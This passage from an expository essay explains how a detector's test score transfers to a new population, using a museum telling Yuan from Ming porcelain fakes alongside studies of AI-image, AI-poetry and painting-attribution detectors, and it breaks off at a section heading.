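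The source and target populations don't have to share any members. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) reserves "transportability" for cases where the two populations don't overlap at all. For example, developers might build a model on patients in Manchester hospitals and then apply it to people who visit primary care services. Reweighting can work here, as it can for Yuan and Ming, if both populations contain the same kinds of case and the model does equally well on each kind in both populations.

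### Choosing the kinds with causal knowledge

Whether the condition of equal performance holds depends on how finely the tester divides the items. Suppose half of the skilled Yuan fakes had a bright glaze, and the system caught 80% of those but only 20% of the dull ones, which averages to the 50% in the original test. If all skilled Ming fakes have a dull glaze, a tester who recorded both glaze and workmanship could reweight with three kinds and get the right answer, 42.5%.

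A tester can only divide items by features that someone has recorded. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) identifies the same difficulty in text, where a language model can't capture some of the variables that change between source and target. Correcting only for the observed part of the shift can then mislead evaluators. The paper therefore derives a bound on performance that depends on how strong the omitted variables are.

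Adding more features does not always help. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) study when the effect of a treatment in one population can be carried over to another, and show that the right correction depends on what causes what. They complain that researchers usually list threats to such inferences but leave unstated the assumptions that would justify them.

Their example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles that estimates a treatment's effect at each age. People in New York are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, researchers can reweight by New York's ages:

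P\*(y ∣ do(x)) = Σ P(y ∣ do(x), z) × P\*(z)

In this formula, x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The term do(x) means that experimenters assigned the treatment, and the star marks New York.

Now suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency doesn't affect the outcome, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers have the same age distribution as people in Los Angeles but learn languages earlier, the average effect is the same in both cities, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If the difference in proficiency reflects a difference in age, some reweighting may be necessary. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion rather than a statistical one.

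A *selection diagram* records the assumptions that determine whether a score can be corrected. It has arrows from causes to effects, and a square node pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. If no square points to a variable, the researcher assumes that its mechanism is the same in both.

The museum could make the same mistake with price. Suppose the tester recorded price instead of workmanship, and in the Yuan test every crude fake was cheap and every skilled one was expensive. In the Ming population, 70% of fakes are expensive, and the correct calculation depends on why.

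| What differs between Yuan and Ming | Where the square points | Share of Ming fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ming forgers are more skilled, so their fakes cost more | Workmanship | 63.5%, after reweighting |
| Collectors pay more for Ming, but workmanship is the same | Price | 86%, without reweighting |
| The system handles Ming fakes of the same workmanship differently | The system's verdict | Unknown from the Yuan test |

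The museum can't tell which row applies from a record of prices and Yuan verdicts, but someone who knows the forgery trade might be able to. Pearl and Bareinboim developed the method for the effects of treatments, but they note that it can also help transfer statistical findings between observational studies.

### Ranges in place of a single figure

Sometimes the museum can't defend the condition of equal performance but can say roughly how badly it might fail. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) replaces the assumption of equal outcomes with a model that has one adjustable parameter. For a yes-or-no outcome, the parameter multiplies the odds of "yes" among people with the same characteristics. Analysts can choose its range based on what prevalence is plausible in the target, then report how the prediction model's error varies over that range.

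The museum could do something similar with the catch rate for skilled fakes. If the odds of catching one are between a quarter of the Yuan odds and the full Yuan odds, the rate is between 20% and 50%, and the catch rate for all Ming fakes is between 42.5% and 63.5%. To catch 80% of all Ming fakes, the system would have to catch about 74% of the skilled ones. The museum may find that implausible even if it doesn't know the exact rate.

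*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) extends the causal approach to cases where the data and the diagram don't determine a single answer. Its method searches for the largest target error compatible with both.

One of their examples shows why the worst case matters. In it, an outcome depends on ten measured causes and a hidden disturbance. Another variable, W, tracks the disturbance almost perfectly in two source populations but no better than chance in the target. The table gives the error rates of three classifiers.

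| What the classifier uses | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| An effect of the outcome | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Choosing by the source results would select the classifier that does worst in the target. Restricting the choice to classifiers that use only causes of the outcome would avoid this, but would also rule out the best classifier, which relies on a stable effect of the outcome.

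### A bound on the target error

Machine-learning theorists have asked what a user can guarantee without a causal diagram. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a model's error in the target. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, it holds for every model h in a class of models H:

eₜ(h) ≤ eₛ(h) + ½d + λ

The term eₛ(h) is the model's error rate in the source. It would be 12% in a Yuan test with equal numbers of fakes and genuine pieces.

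The term d is a distance between the source and target populations. Each pair of models in the class has one rate of disagreement on source items and another on target items, and d is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. Measuring d doesn't require knowing the right answers, because it depends only on how often models disagree with each other.

The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class achieves. If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both populations, and a low source error gives little reason to expect a low target error.

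The proof compares h with the model that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most that model's target error plus the rate at which the two models disagree on target items. By the definition of d, this rate is at most ½d higher than their disagreement rate on source items. The two models can disagree on a source item only if at least one of them is wrong, so their source disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

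An earlier version of the bound used a distance that considers every possible set of items. Ben-David and colleagues object that nobody can estimate this distance reliably from a finite sample, and that it counts differences that would never affect the models in question. If every model in the class uses only a vase's outline, and Yuan and Ming vases have similar outlines, then d is small, however much the painting differs. But λ may be large, because outlines may reveal little about whether a piece is fake.

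For a class of powerful image models, d can be so large that the bound is useless. Suppose the class includes one model that flags every piece and another that flags only pieces it classifies as Ming, and the second identifies the dynasty correctly 95% of the time. The two models disagree on 95% of Yuan pieces and 5% of Ming pieces, so ½d is at least 90%. The bound on the error is then at least 12% + 90% = 102%, which is useless because no system's error can exceed 100%. Since d depends on the whole class of models, it can be this large even though the museum's own system might ignore dynasty and do equally well on Ming.

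The sampling term is often too large as well. It equals 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m), where m is the number of unlabelled items from each population and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The *VC dimension* v is the largest number of items that models in the class can label in every possible way, which measures how flexible the class is. With a modest v of 10, 1,000 items from each population and δ at 5%, this term alone is 158 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 2 million items from each population.

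The museum can't calculate λ either, because that requires correct answers for the target items. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining what successful transfer depends on than for predicting a score.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that assuming a pure mix shift does not, in general, allow one to drop a term. In a simple example, thousands of numbered points lie on a line. The odd-numbered points are the source and are all genuine, while the even-numbered points are the target and are all fake. Each model in the class draws a single dividing line and labels everything to its left fake and everything to its right genuine. Any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each population, so the distance d is tiny. But a model that labels every point genuine makes no errors on the source and is wrong on almost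 all of the target.

The example satisfies the definition of mix shift, because no point has one answer in the source and another in the target. It also has a coverage gap, but the result would still hold if the missing points had a very small probability in the source. The same weakness affects photographs. They are almost never exactly alike, so assuming that identical photographs have the same right answer helps the museum very little. The museum needs an assumption about broader kinds, such as skilled fakes with a dull glaze, and evidence that each kind behaves the same way in both populations.

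Ben-David and colleagues also constructed pairs of tasks that look the same in the available data, even though training on reweighted items greatly helps on one task and seriously hurts on the other.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled items

The museum has plenty of photographs of Ming pieces, even if it doesn't know which are fake. It can run the system on them and average the confidence of the verdicts, which gives the simplest estimate of accuracy. If the system's confidence matches how often it is right, an average confidence of 90% means its accuracy should be about 90%. But as *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains, systems tend to become overconfident when the data change, so this method usually overstates accuracy.

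Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC) in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose the system gave correct verdicts on 88% of the pieces in the Yuan test. The tester finds the confidence level that 88% of those verdicts exceeded, say 0.70. If 75% of the verdicts on Ming pieces exceed 0.70, ATC predicts 75% accuracy on those pieces. On tests that included blurred images, newly collected datasets and new subpopulations, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. ATC works only if the relation between confidence and error stays stable.

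Later comparisons found many cases where that fails. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 10 such methods on 29 target datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it compared the models' predicted order with their true order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal. ATC's correlation was 0.95 on one set of artificially corrupted images and above 0.7 on 19 of the 29 datasets. On chest X-rays from a subgroup of patients, its correlation was only 0.05, and the average over all 10 methods was negative. Even a high correlation would not be enough for the museum, because a method can rank models correctly and still misestimate their accuracy.

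The methods did especially badly when there was a misleading cue. In one dataset of faces, the training images of blond people were mostly of women, and the test images showed blond men. Models confidently classified the men as not blond, so the errors could not be detected from the models' confidence. The methods worked much better when Yu and colleagues divided another dataset into groups without such a cue.

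Researchers have since tried to rely less on a single measure of confidence. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) also uses how widely a model's predictions spread across the possible classes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a broadly trained foundation model as an outside reference, because a model's own confidence can mislead and several models can agree on the same wrong answers. Adding the reference model generally improved on earlier methods, though it may also be badly calibrated after a shift.

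In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust confidence separately for each class because models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Across three image-classification tasks, the adjustment cut the average error of ATC's accuracy estimates from 4.4 to 3.5 percentage points. But when the target contained only the two rarest classes, the adjusted methods were still wrong by 21.7 points on average, compared with 27.0 without the adjustment. The work mainly concerns changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner, and its results are weaker evidence about other kinds of shift.

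### Why no method works without assumptions

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy without further assumptions, even with complete knowledge of the source population and of how common every kind of item is in the target. The accuracy depends on Pₜ(y ∣ x), which unlabelled items don't reveal. An assumption is sufficient only if it leaves one possible Pₜ(y ∣ x). Assuming a pure mix shift with full coverage does this, and so does assuming a pure prevalence shift, but the two assumptions can give different accuracy estimates from the same data.

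Suppose the museum runs the system on 1,000 Ming pieces and it flags 138. In the Yuan test, which had equal numbers of fakes and genuine pieces, the system had 86% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If only prevalence has changed, those two rates still apply, and 138 flags imply that 50 of the 1,000 pieces are fake. If only the mix has changed, a flagged piece is as likely to be fake as a flagged piece was in the Yuan test, and a passed piece is as likely to be fake as a passed piece was.

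| | Only prevalence changed | Only the mix changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes among the 138 flagged pieces | 43 | About 124 |
| Fakes among the 862 passed pieces | 7 | About 116 |
| Fakes in the whole collection | 50 | About 240 |
| Correct verdicts | 89.8% | About 87.0% |

The two accuracies are close, but the museum would act very differently on 7 undetected fakes than on 116. Running the system on more unlabelled pieces would only confirm that it flags about 13.8% of them. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise notes that identifying the type of shift from unlabelled data is generally difficult or impossible.

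Every method that works without labels therefore relies on an assumption, whether or not its users state it. For example, *confidence optimal transport*, a baseline in *ALSA* (2025), compares the classes a model predicts in the target with the true classes in the source. It counts a large difference as error, which makes sense only if the classes are about as common in the target as in the source. A simplified version based on verdicts alone would compare the 13.8% of target items flagged with the 50% of source items that are fake, and estimate an error of about 36%. If only prevalence had changed, the true error would be 10.2%.

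Labelling a few items from the target can show whether prevalence or the mix changed when unlabelled items can't. If the museum sends a laboratory 20 flagged pieces chosen at random, about 6 should be fakes under a change in prevalence alone, and about 18 under a change in the mix alone.

Precise estimates take more labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return several plausible answers when they are unsure. They should include the right answer at a set rate for every class, without returning too many answers to be useful. The paper proves that even unlimited unlabelled target items can't, in general, determine the thresholds this requires. Two targets can look identical without labels but need different thresholds, so a rule that reaches the set rate on both must return more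 answers than necessary on one.

The number of labels needed for each class grows with the inverse square of the error allowed in the thresholds and with the logarithm of the number of classes. Halving the allowed error therefore takes about four times as many labels, and going from 10 classes to 100 roughly doubles the number per class. Han and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result. Assumptions such as a pure mix shift or prevalence shift can restore guarantees without target labels, if the user has grounds for them.

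The museum can also combine a few laboratory results with the system's verdicts on the whole collection, a method called *prediction-powered inference*. Suppose the system flags 13.8% of all pieces. In a random sample of 100 pieces, it flags 14, but the laboratory finds only 5 fakes. The system's verdicts overstate the share of fakes in the sample by 9 percentage points, so the museum subtracts 9 from 13.8 and estimates that 4.8% of the collection is fake.

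This simple version requires the tested pieces to be a random sample of the collection. If the laboratory has tested mostly recent acquisitions, the museum has to correct for a mix shift within its own collection. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that the museum must then also decide whether the estimate describes all its pieces or only the untested ones, since the share of fakes may differ between the two.

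## Similarity in the cues a system uses: evidence from forgery detectors

A museum that wants to correct its Yuan score has to decide which kinds of fake to count separately. Yuan and Ming porcelain differ in many ways, but most of the differences will not change a given system's verdicts. The differences that matter affect the system's *cues*, the features of an item that it uses to reach a verdict, whether or not the tester had them in mind.

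Whether two populations are similar therefore depends on the system. Yuan and Ming porcelain are alike for a detector if the cues it uses separate fake from genuine equally well in both. AUROC measures this separation. A museum that keeps its old threshold also needs the suspicion scores not to shift between the two.

### Reign marks and cobalt

Potters at the Ming imperial kilns often painted the name of the emperor's reign on the base of a piece. Such reign marks are rare on Yuan porcelain. Suppose some forgers add one to their Yuan fakes, and a detector learns to treat a mark as a sign of forgery. This cue works well on Yuan porcelain, but on Ming porcelain it would make the detector flag genuine imperial pieces, which is a case of concept shift.

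A detector that checked the style of the mark instead could also make mistakes, because people can add marks later. *Distinguishing Genuine Imperial Qing Dynasty Porcelain from Ancient Replicas* describes a mark whose cobalt was much purer than that in the blue enamel elsewhere on the piece. Someone may have added that mark in the 19th century.

Whether a pigment-based detector that works on Yuan porcelain also works on Ming porcelain depends on which property of the pigment it uses. *Effect of Luanbai Glaze on the Coloration of Cobalt Pigment* describes Yuan blue-and-white porcelain as having cobalt-blue motifs under a transparent glaze, and Ming potters also painted with cobalt. According to the Qing study, Ming cobalt came from Asian ores that also contained iron and manganese. If genuine pieces from both dynasties contain such impurities, and forgers of both use refined modern cobalt,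 a detector that flags very pure cobalt should work about as well on Ming blue-and-white as on Yuan. But a detector trained on the manganese levels of genuine Yuan pieces needs the two dynasties' cobalt to match more closely. If Ming cobalt contains much more manganese, this detector might flag most genuine Ming pieces.

The study measured composition with X-ray fluorescence, which identifies the chemical elements in a material. A system given only photographs has to rely on colour, which also depends on the kiln. The same ores give blackish or greenish hues if there is too much oxygen during firing. Two populations with identical pigment could therefore differ in colour in the photographs given to the museum's system.

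### Shortcut learning

A system has learned a *shortcut* if it relies on an unintended cue that predicts the right answer in its training data but fails when conditions change. Navigating.art's *What a confidence score can't tell you*, an essay by Kiersten Thamm, gives examples from the attribution of paintings. A classifier might respond to the lighting used in one photographic campaign, the dimensions of the image files, or the varnish shared by paintings in one collection. If the test images come from the same sources as the training images, the shortcut will raise the test score.

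Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, show how little one can learn about this from the source score. They compared four ways of building FOX, a detector of AI-generated images, on top of DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. They measured AUROC on the population that supplied the training images and on images from five other generators. AUROC is multiplied by 100 here and below, so guessing scores 50.

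| How they built the detector | Training population | Five other generators |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the image model unchanged and train only a classifier on top | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| Adapt the image model and keep the last version | 99.9 | 97.6 |
| Adapt it and keep the version that does best on the training population | 99.9 | 95.0 |
| Adapt it and keep the version that does best on a separate collection of images | 99.9 | 99.7 |

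The three adapted detectors tie on the training population but differ by almost 5 points on the other generators. The unchanged model scores lowest on the training population but transfers better than two of the adapted detectors. Giakoumoglou and colleagues think that adaptation can make a model memorize traces specific to the generators it was trained on. A tester who saw only the scores on the training population could not tell which detector had done this.

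Relying on a shortcut is sometimes fine. Some image generators stamp a visible watermark on their output, and a detector that relies on the watermark will classify those images correctly. That accuracy transfers to any population of images in which the watermarks survive.

### AI images that people have shared online

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detector configurations on images that had circulated publicly, many of them as evidence for claims about news events. The benchmark contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

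The team found the fakes through scheduled searches of news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media posts, using language models to propose candidates and draft labels. Human reviewers then checked the evidence for each image. They accepted an image as fake only on evidence such as the creator's disclosure that AI was used, the original photograph, or a published investigation establishing that the image was fake. A genuine photograph with a false caption did not count. The team did not use AI-image detectors to choose images, so the selection did not favour fakes that existing detectors could catch. However, it leaves out fakes that nobody has exposed.

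Ten of the configurations were *visual detectors*, which output a suspicion score without using a language model. Yu and colleagues compared each detector's results with its average on eight older benchmarks that contain both fake and genuine images. For all ten, recall fell by 21 to 70 percentage points and AUROC fell by 7 to 45 points. The table shows four of them.

| Visual detector | Balanced accuracy, older benchmarks | Balanced accuracy, WildAIGC-Bench | AUROC, older benchmarks | AUROC, WildAIGC-Bench |
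|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 95.0% | 60.6% | 98.6 | 56.6 |
| OmniAID | 91.0% | 62.5% | 96.8 | 72.1 |
| B-Free | 86.9% | 66.6% | 92.3 | 74.7 |
| DRCT | 69.0% | 57.8% | 75.4 | 66.0 |

PE-518, trained for the study, had the best average on the older benchmarks. It had learned from the training portion of one of them, but its average on the others was still 94.4%. On WildAIGC-Bench it wrongly flagged only 1.7% of the genuine photographs, slightly fewer than on the older benchmarks, but its recall fell from 92.7% to 22.8%. Its AUROC was 56.6, which means it could hardly tell which of two images was the fake, so the cues it had used before were not much help on the new images. A stricter threshold alone could have lowered both rates, but it would not have changed the AUROC.

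Four of the older benchmarks also consist of images from online communities or social networks, and every visual detector scored lower on WildAIGC-Bench than its average across those four. Sets of internet images can still differ from one another. For example, one of the four took its fakes from accounts that openly share AI images, whereas many of the fakes in WildAIGC-Bench circulated as real photographs. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to realistic images, small edits and the damage done to files when people share them, together. Their comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

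Eight of the other configurations were general-purpose models that accept both images and text, such as Gemini and GPT. They averaged 73.1% balanced accuracy, compared with 58.0% for the visual detectors. The best, Gemini-3.8-Flash, reached 79.2%. Yu and colleagues did not run these models on the older benchmarks, so the results show that the models did better than the visual detectors on this population, but not that their performance transferred.

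The two groups also differed in which images they got wrong. All ten visual detectors missed the same 94 fakes, and Gemini caught 45 of those. B-Free, a visual detector, caught 79 fakes that Gemini missed. No single ordering of the images from easy to hard would fit both groups. Combining the two kinds of system did not reliably help. When the team paired a visual detector with a general-purpose model and flagged an image if either system did, recall and false alarms each typically rose by about 9 points. Balanced accuracy improved in only 35 of the 80 pairs.

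### Cropped posts and edited photographs

Of the 600 fakes, 126 were surrounded by other material, such as the text and buttons of a social media post. Yu and colleagues ran every detector on these images in full and again after cropping them to the picture alone. Cropping raised recall by an average of 5.0 points for the visual detectors but lowered it by 12.8 points for the general-purpose models.

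The team then sorted the posts by what the crop had removed. The table shows the average change in recall, excluding 10 posts the team could not classify.

| What the crop removed | Posts | General-purpose models | Visual detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sign of AI generation, such as a watermark | 25 | −23.0 points | +3.6 points |
| Text about the claim | 44 | −10.8 points | +5.2 points |
| Both | 12 | −44.8 points | +5.8 points |
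| Neither | 35 | +1.1 points | +4.6 points |

The general-purpose models had evidently used the watermarks and captions. GPT-5.6-sol rejected a picture of a train when the watermark of Sora, a video generator, was visible, but accepted the picture as plausible news footage when the watermark was cropped out. It also rejected a post about a cricket final because the players seemed unlikely to have appeared together there, but accepted the same pictures without the caption. A newsroom that receives whole posts should therefore expect different results from this model than one that receives only crops of the same pictures. The surrounding text mostly interfered with the visual detectors.

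Yu and colleagues also tested detectors on 20 edited photographs for which they had the originals. Both versions show the same scene, so a detector can only tell them apart by responding to the edit. On 17 of the 20 pairs, most configurations accepted both versions as real. One edit removed two parked vehicles from a photograph that someone had submitted as proof of clearing a fire hazard, and no configuration judged both versions correctly. Gemini did best, with 8 pairs right. PE-518 got none right, and gave the edited version the higher suspicion score in only 9 pairs.

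B-Free gave the edit the higher score in 13 of the 20 pairs but classified both versions correctly in only 4. In the other 9, both scores fell on the same side of its fixed threshold. Three other visual detectors each scored the edit higher in 14 pairs. A detector that guessed would do at least that well about 6% of the time, so with ten detectors and only 20 pairs, this is weak evidence that any of them responded to the edits.

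### Lost cues and misplaced thresholds

FOX's results separate the two kinds of failure more clearly. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested it on images from 33 generators absent from its training data. Its average AUROC was 96.1, even though 98.4% of the fakes in its training data came from a single model. It scored at least 90 on 32 of the generators and 53.6 on the other, FLUX.2 Klein. The table compares FOX with other detectors on FLUX.2 Klein and Adobe Firefly. The accuracy figures use a fixed threshold of 0.5.

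| Detector | Generator | AUROC | Accuracy | Likely state of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOX | FLUX.2 Klein | 53.6 | 53.8% | Lost |
| DeFake | FLUX.2 Klein | 86.5 | 78.4% | Mostly works |
| RINE | FLUX.2 Klein | 11.9 | 35.1% | Reversed |
| FOX | Firefly | 90.0 | 58.7% | Works, but the threshold is wrong |
| B-Free | Firefly | 99.9 | 98.6% | Works |

On FLUX.2 Klein, FOX barely ranks fakes above genuine images, so moving its threshold is unlikely to help much. But DeFake detects many of these fakes, so the images contain usable evidence. DeFake is the better choice for someone worried mainly about this generator, although its average AUROC over the 33 generators is 11 points lower than FOX's. RINE usually scores genuine images here as more suspicious than fakes, so its users would do better to reverse its verdicts, but they would have to test it on labelled images to know this.

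On Firefly, FOX still ranks a fake above a genuine image 90% of the time, but its accuracy is close to chance. The genuine images were the same for every generator, and FOX was 99.8% accurate on an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.3, so it must have flagged very few genuine images. Almost all its errors on Firefly must therefore be missed fakes. If the accuracy figure weights both classes equally, FOX caught only about 18% of the Firefly images. Most of the rest scored below 0.5, but usually still above the genuine images.

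A lower threshold would fix much of this. An AUROC of 90 guarantees that some threshold gives a balanced accuracy of at least 77%. Otherwise, the curve of sensitivity against the false-positive rate would stay too close to the diagonal for the area under it to reach 90. But a user can't tell from the AUROC where that threshold is. Finding it requires labelled fakes from the new generator or a good reason to expect a particular change in the scores.

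The museum needs a different remedy for each failure. If the system still ranks Ming fakes above genuine pieces, a modest number of laboratory results may be enough to set a new threshold. If the system's cue no longer separates the fakes from genuine pieces, the museum needs another detector or new training data.

### Detectors of AI-written classical poetry

A cue can also disappear when the genre changes. In *Who Wrote This Line?*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) built ChangAn, a collection of 10,276 poems in classical Chinese forms by 282 modern writers and 20,388 more by four language models, and ran 12 detectors on it. They left out ancient poems because a language model might recognize those from memory.

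One of them, Fast-DetectGPT, compares the words of a text with alternatives that a language model might have used. It relies on the fact that AI-written text tends to contain words that the model rates as more probable than the alternatives. On ChangAn its AUROC was 49.7, no better than guessing. Li and colleagues suggest that the strict rules of rhythm and parallelism leave any poet, human or machine, few alternatives to choose from, but they did not test this explanation separately.

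A simpler method, measuring how predictable the words are to a language model, reached 83.9. The AI poems therefore differ statistically from the human ones, but not in the feature that Fast-DetectGPT measures. The Chinese version of another detector, AIGC-Detector-V3, reached only 72.4, so a detector built for Chinese text was not a safer choice for classical Chinese poetry.

Li and colleagues also gave the detectors 12 poems at a time. The predictability method's AUROC rose to almost 100, while Fast-DetectGPT's fell to 45.3. More text helps a detector only if the cue it relies on is present, at least weakly, in that text.

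A detector's accuracy also depends on how people use the generator. The predictability method had an AUROC of 93.3 on poems that the models wrote directly, but 74.7 when the models criticized and revised their drafts. Testing only on first drafts would therefore overestimate how well the method works when people ask a model to revise its poems.

RoBERTa, a language model that the team trained on 80% of the collection, did best, scoring 95.0 on poems held back from training. This shows that the poems contain cues that a system can learn. But the test poems came from the same population as the training poems, so the result doesn't show that RoBERTa would recognize the work of a fifth language model. Li and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to other generators, and that they may have left out effective detectors.

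The same distinction applies to results on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of images from social media in 2024. Its creators reported accuracies of 61% to 69% for three open-source detectors and 82% for the best commercial one, according to *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025). Calling every image fake would have scored 61%. Castaneda and colleagues raised the accuracy of one of the open-source approaches from 63% to 81% with better training settings. They trained on 60% of the benchmark's images and tested on the other 40%, so their detector learned cues from the same population it was tested on. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe the fakes and detectors of that time.

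### AI attribution of paintings

Systems that attribute paintings are closer to the museum's problem. In *A deep learning perspective on Rubens' attribution*, Afifi, Kalimullin and colleagues (2025) trained five neural networks to recognize the work of the Flemish painter Peter Paul Rubens and combined their outputs. They cut each painting into small squares so that the networks would rely on brushwork and surface texture instead of composition. The project served the interests of the company Art Discovery.

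The system classified 12 of 14 test paintings correctly (about 85%), with a Wilson interval from about 60% to 96%. Nine of the paintings were by Rubens, so answering "Rubens" every time would have scored 64%.

One of its mistakes resembles the step from Yuan to Ming on a smaller scale. The system rejected *Head of a Young Man*, a study from 1601–1602 that most specialists accept as a Rubens, because none of the squares reached the threshold. The training set consisted mainly of large, dynamic scenes from the 1610s to the 1640s with many figures, and contained few close-up studies of heads. Afifi and colleagues therefore treat the verdict as a sign that the painting differs from the training works, not as evidence against its authenticity. But a museum with a disputed painting could not tell from the score alone which explanation applied.

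They also state that the system has no knowledge of historical context or of how an artist's style develops, and that it should support experts rather than replace them. The system's comparison works were mostly by Rubens's contemporaries, such as Anthony van Dyck, who were not trying to deceive anyone. The test result is therefore weak evidence about whether the system can catch a skilled modern forgery.

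Navigating.art raises the same concern about two systems with much higher scores. One distinguished Jackson Pollock's paintings from other works with 98.9% accuracy, and the other reached 98% for Raphael. The Raphael team trained its system on 49 accepted Raphaels and 49 works by other artists. Works by other named painters can't represent every kind of disputed Raphael, such as a workshop copy or a deliberate imitation. The team says that authentication also needs provenance, material studies and other evidence, and that its system contributes to only one part of the process.

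Accuracy can vary greatly by period even when nobody is trying to deceive. In *ShiftedBronzes*, Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested systems that date ancient Chinese bronze vessels. The best system assigned 78% of vessels to the correct period, out of 11 possible periods. It correctly dated 88% of vessels from the early Shang dynasty but only 33% of those from the middle of the Warring States period. Both groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a museum with mostly Warring States bronzes should not rely on the overall figure of 78%.

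### Can anyone observe a system's cues?

Experiments on a system can test guesses about its cues, even though the cues are hidden inside it and researchers may not be able to list them all. A definition of similarity that depends on cues can therefore still be useful.

Controlled edits give the most direct evidence of which cues a system uses. If removing a watermark changes a verdict and removing a blank margin doesn't, the system probably used the watermark. But it is hard to change only one thing. Cropping a post also makes the picture larger relative to the frame, so Yu and colleagues also tested posts with the surroundings blurred and the picture left at its original size. PE-518 caught 13 of the 126 fakes in the original posts, 16 with blurred surroundings and 18 after cropping. Removing the surrounding detail therefore seems to account for only part of the gain, though the blur also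 creates an artificial border, which may have had its own effect. Another detector, DDA, caught 43 fakes both with blurred surroundings and after cropping, but its verdicts differed on 16 images, so an unchanged total does not prove that an edit had no effect.

With paired items, the tester doesn't have to make artificial changes. The edited photographs in WildAIGC-Bench are ones that people circulated, and each is paired with its original, which holds the scene constant. A detector that gives both versions nearly the same score has not responded to the edit. If the scores differ, the pair doesn't show why. The detector may have responded to the altered object or to a trace that the editing software left across the whole image. Such pairs are also hard to find.

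*Interpretability* methods try to show how a system reaches its output. Castaneda and colleagues made heatmaps of the regions that most influenced three detectors with accuracies of 79% to 81%. These regions differed between detectors even when their verdicts matched, so detectors with similar scores can use different cues. But a heatmap that highlights a mouth doesn't show whether the detector responded to the teeth, the lighting or the file compression.

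Written explanations are easier to read, but they are also easier to misinterpret. After FOX reaches a verdict, a separate language model writes a justification based on the image, the verdict and some information from the detector. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues replaced that information with information from a different image, the justifications matched the reference explanations less closely, so they do depend partly on the detector's information. The researchers nonetheless warn that the text is not a complete account of the decision. When FOX wrongly flagged a genuine photograph of a cyclist, the text described the skin as overly smooth and "plastic-like", an explanation that would have sounded just as convincing if the verdict had been right.

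Explanations from general-purpose models need the same care. Kimi-K3 classified a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake, with the explanation that the real sign had survived the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires. It did so even after the team cropped out the generator's mark, which is consistent with that explanation. But the picture might also have been in its training data, along with an article exposing it as fake. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier exposure may have affected their results.

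The museum can use such evidence without a complete list of cues. It can test reign marks the same way as the blue decoration, by hiding them in photographs of genuine Ming pieces. If the suspicion scores hardly change, the system probably isn't using the marks, and it matters less that Yuan porcelain rarely has them. The system might still depend on a difference that no specialist has thought of.

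## How test items are selected and what the selection does to a score

A fake can be included in a test only after someone has exposed it, because until then its owner's catalogue lists it as genuine. The fakes in a test are therefore the ones that people have caught, and these are probably easier to detect than the rest.

Suppose 1,000 Yuan fakes exist and specialists have exposed 600 of them. A detector catches 90% of the exposed fakes but only 30% of the other 400. Testers can use only exposed fakes, so the detector scores about 90%. Across all 1,000 fakes, it catches 540 + 120 = 660, or 66%. WildAIGC-Bench has the same limitation because it includes only fakes that someone could document.

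The 24-point gap is the share of fakes that nobody has exposed (40%) multiplied by the difference between the two catch rates (60 points). *The effect of validation group bias on screening tests* (1985) describes a similar bias in tests for coronary artery disease. The size of that bias depends on how common symptomatic disease is and how differently the test performs in people with and without symptoms.

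The museum can't measure the detector's catch rate for unexposed fakes. Even if the museum knew there were 400 of them, the detector might catch none or all, so the overall catch rate could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. The cues the detector uses give some indication of how well it would do on these fakes. If it relies on the same signs as human specialists, it will probably miss the fakes they missed, but if it responds to something no specialist can see, it might catch unexposed fakes as often as exposed ones.

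### Verification bias

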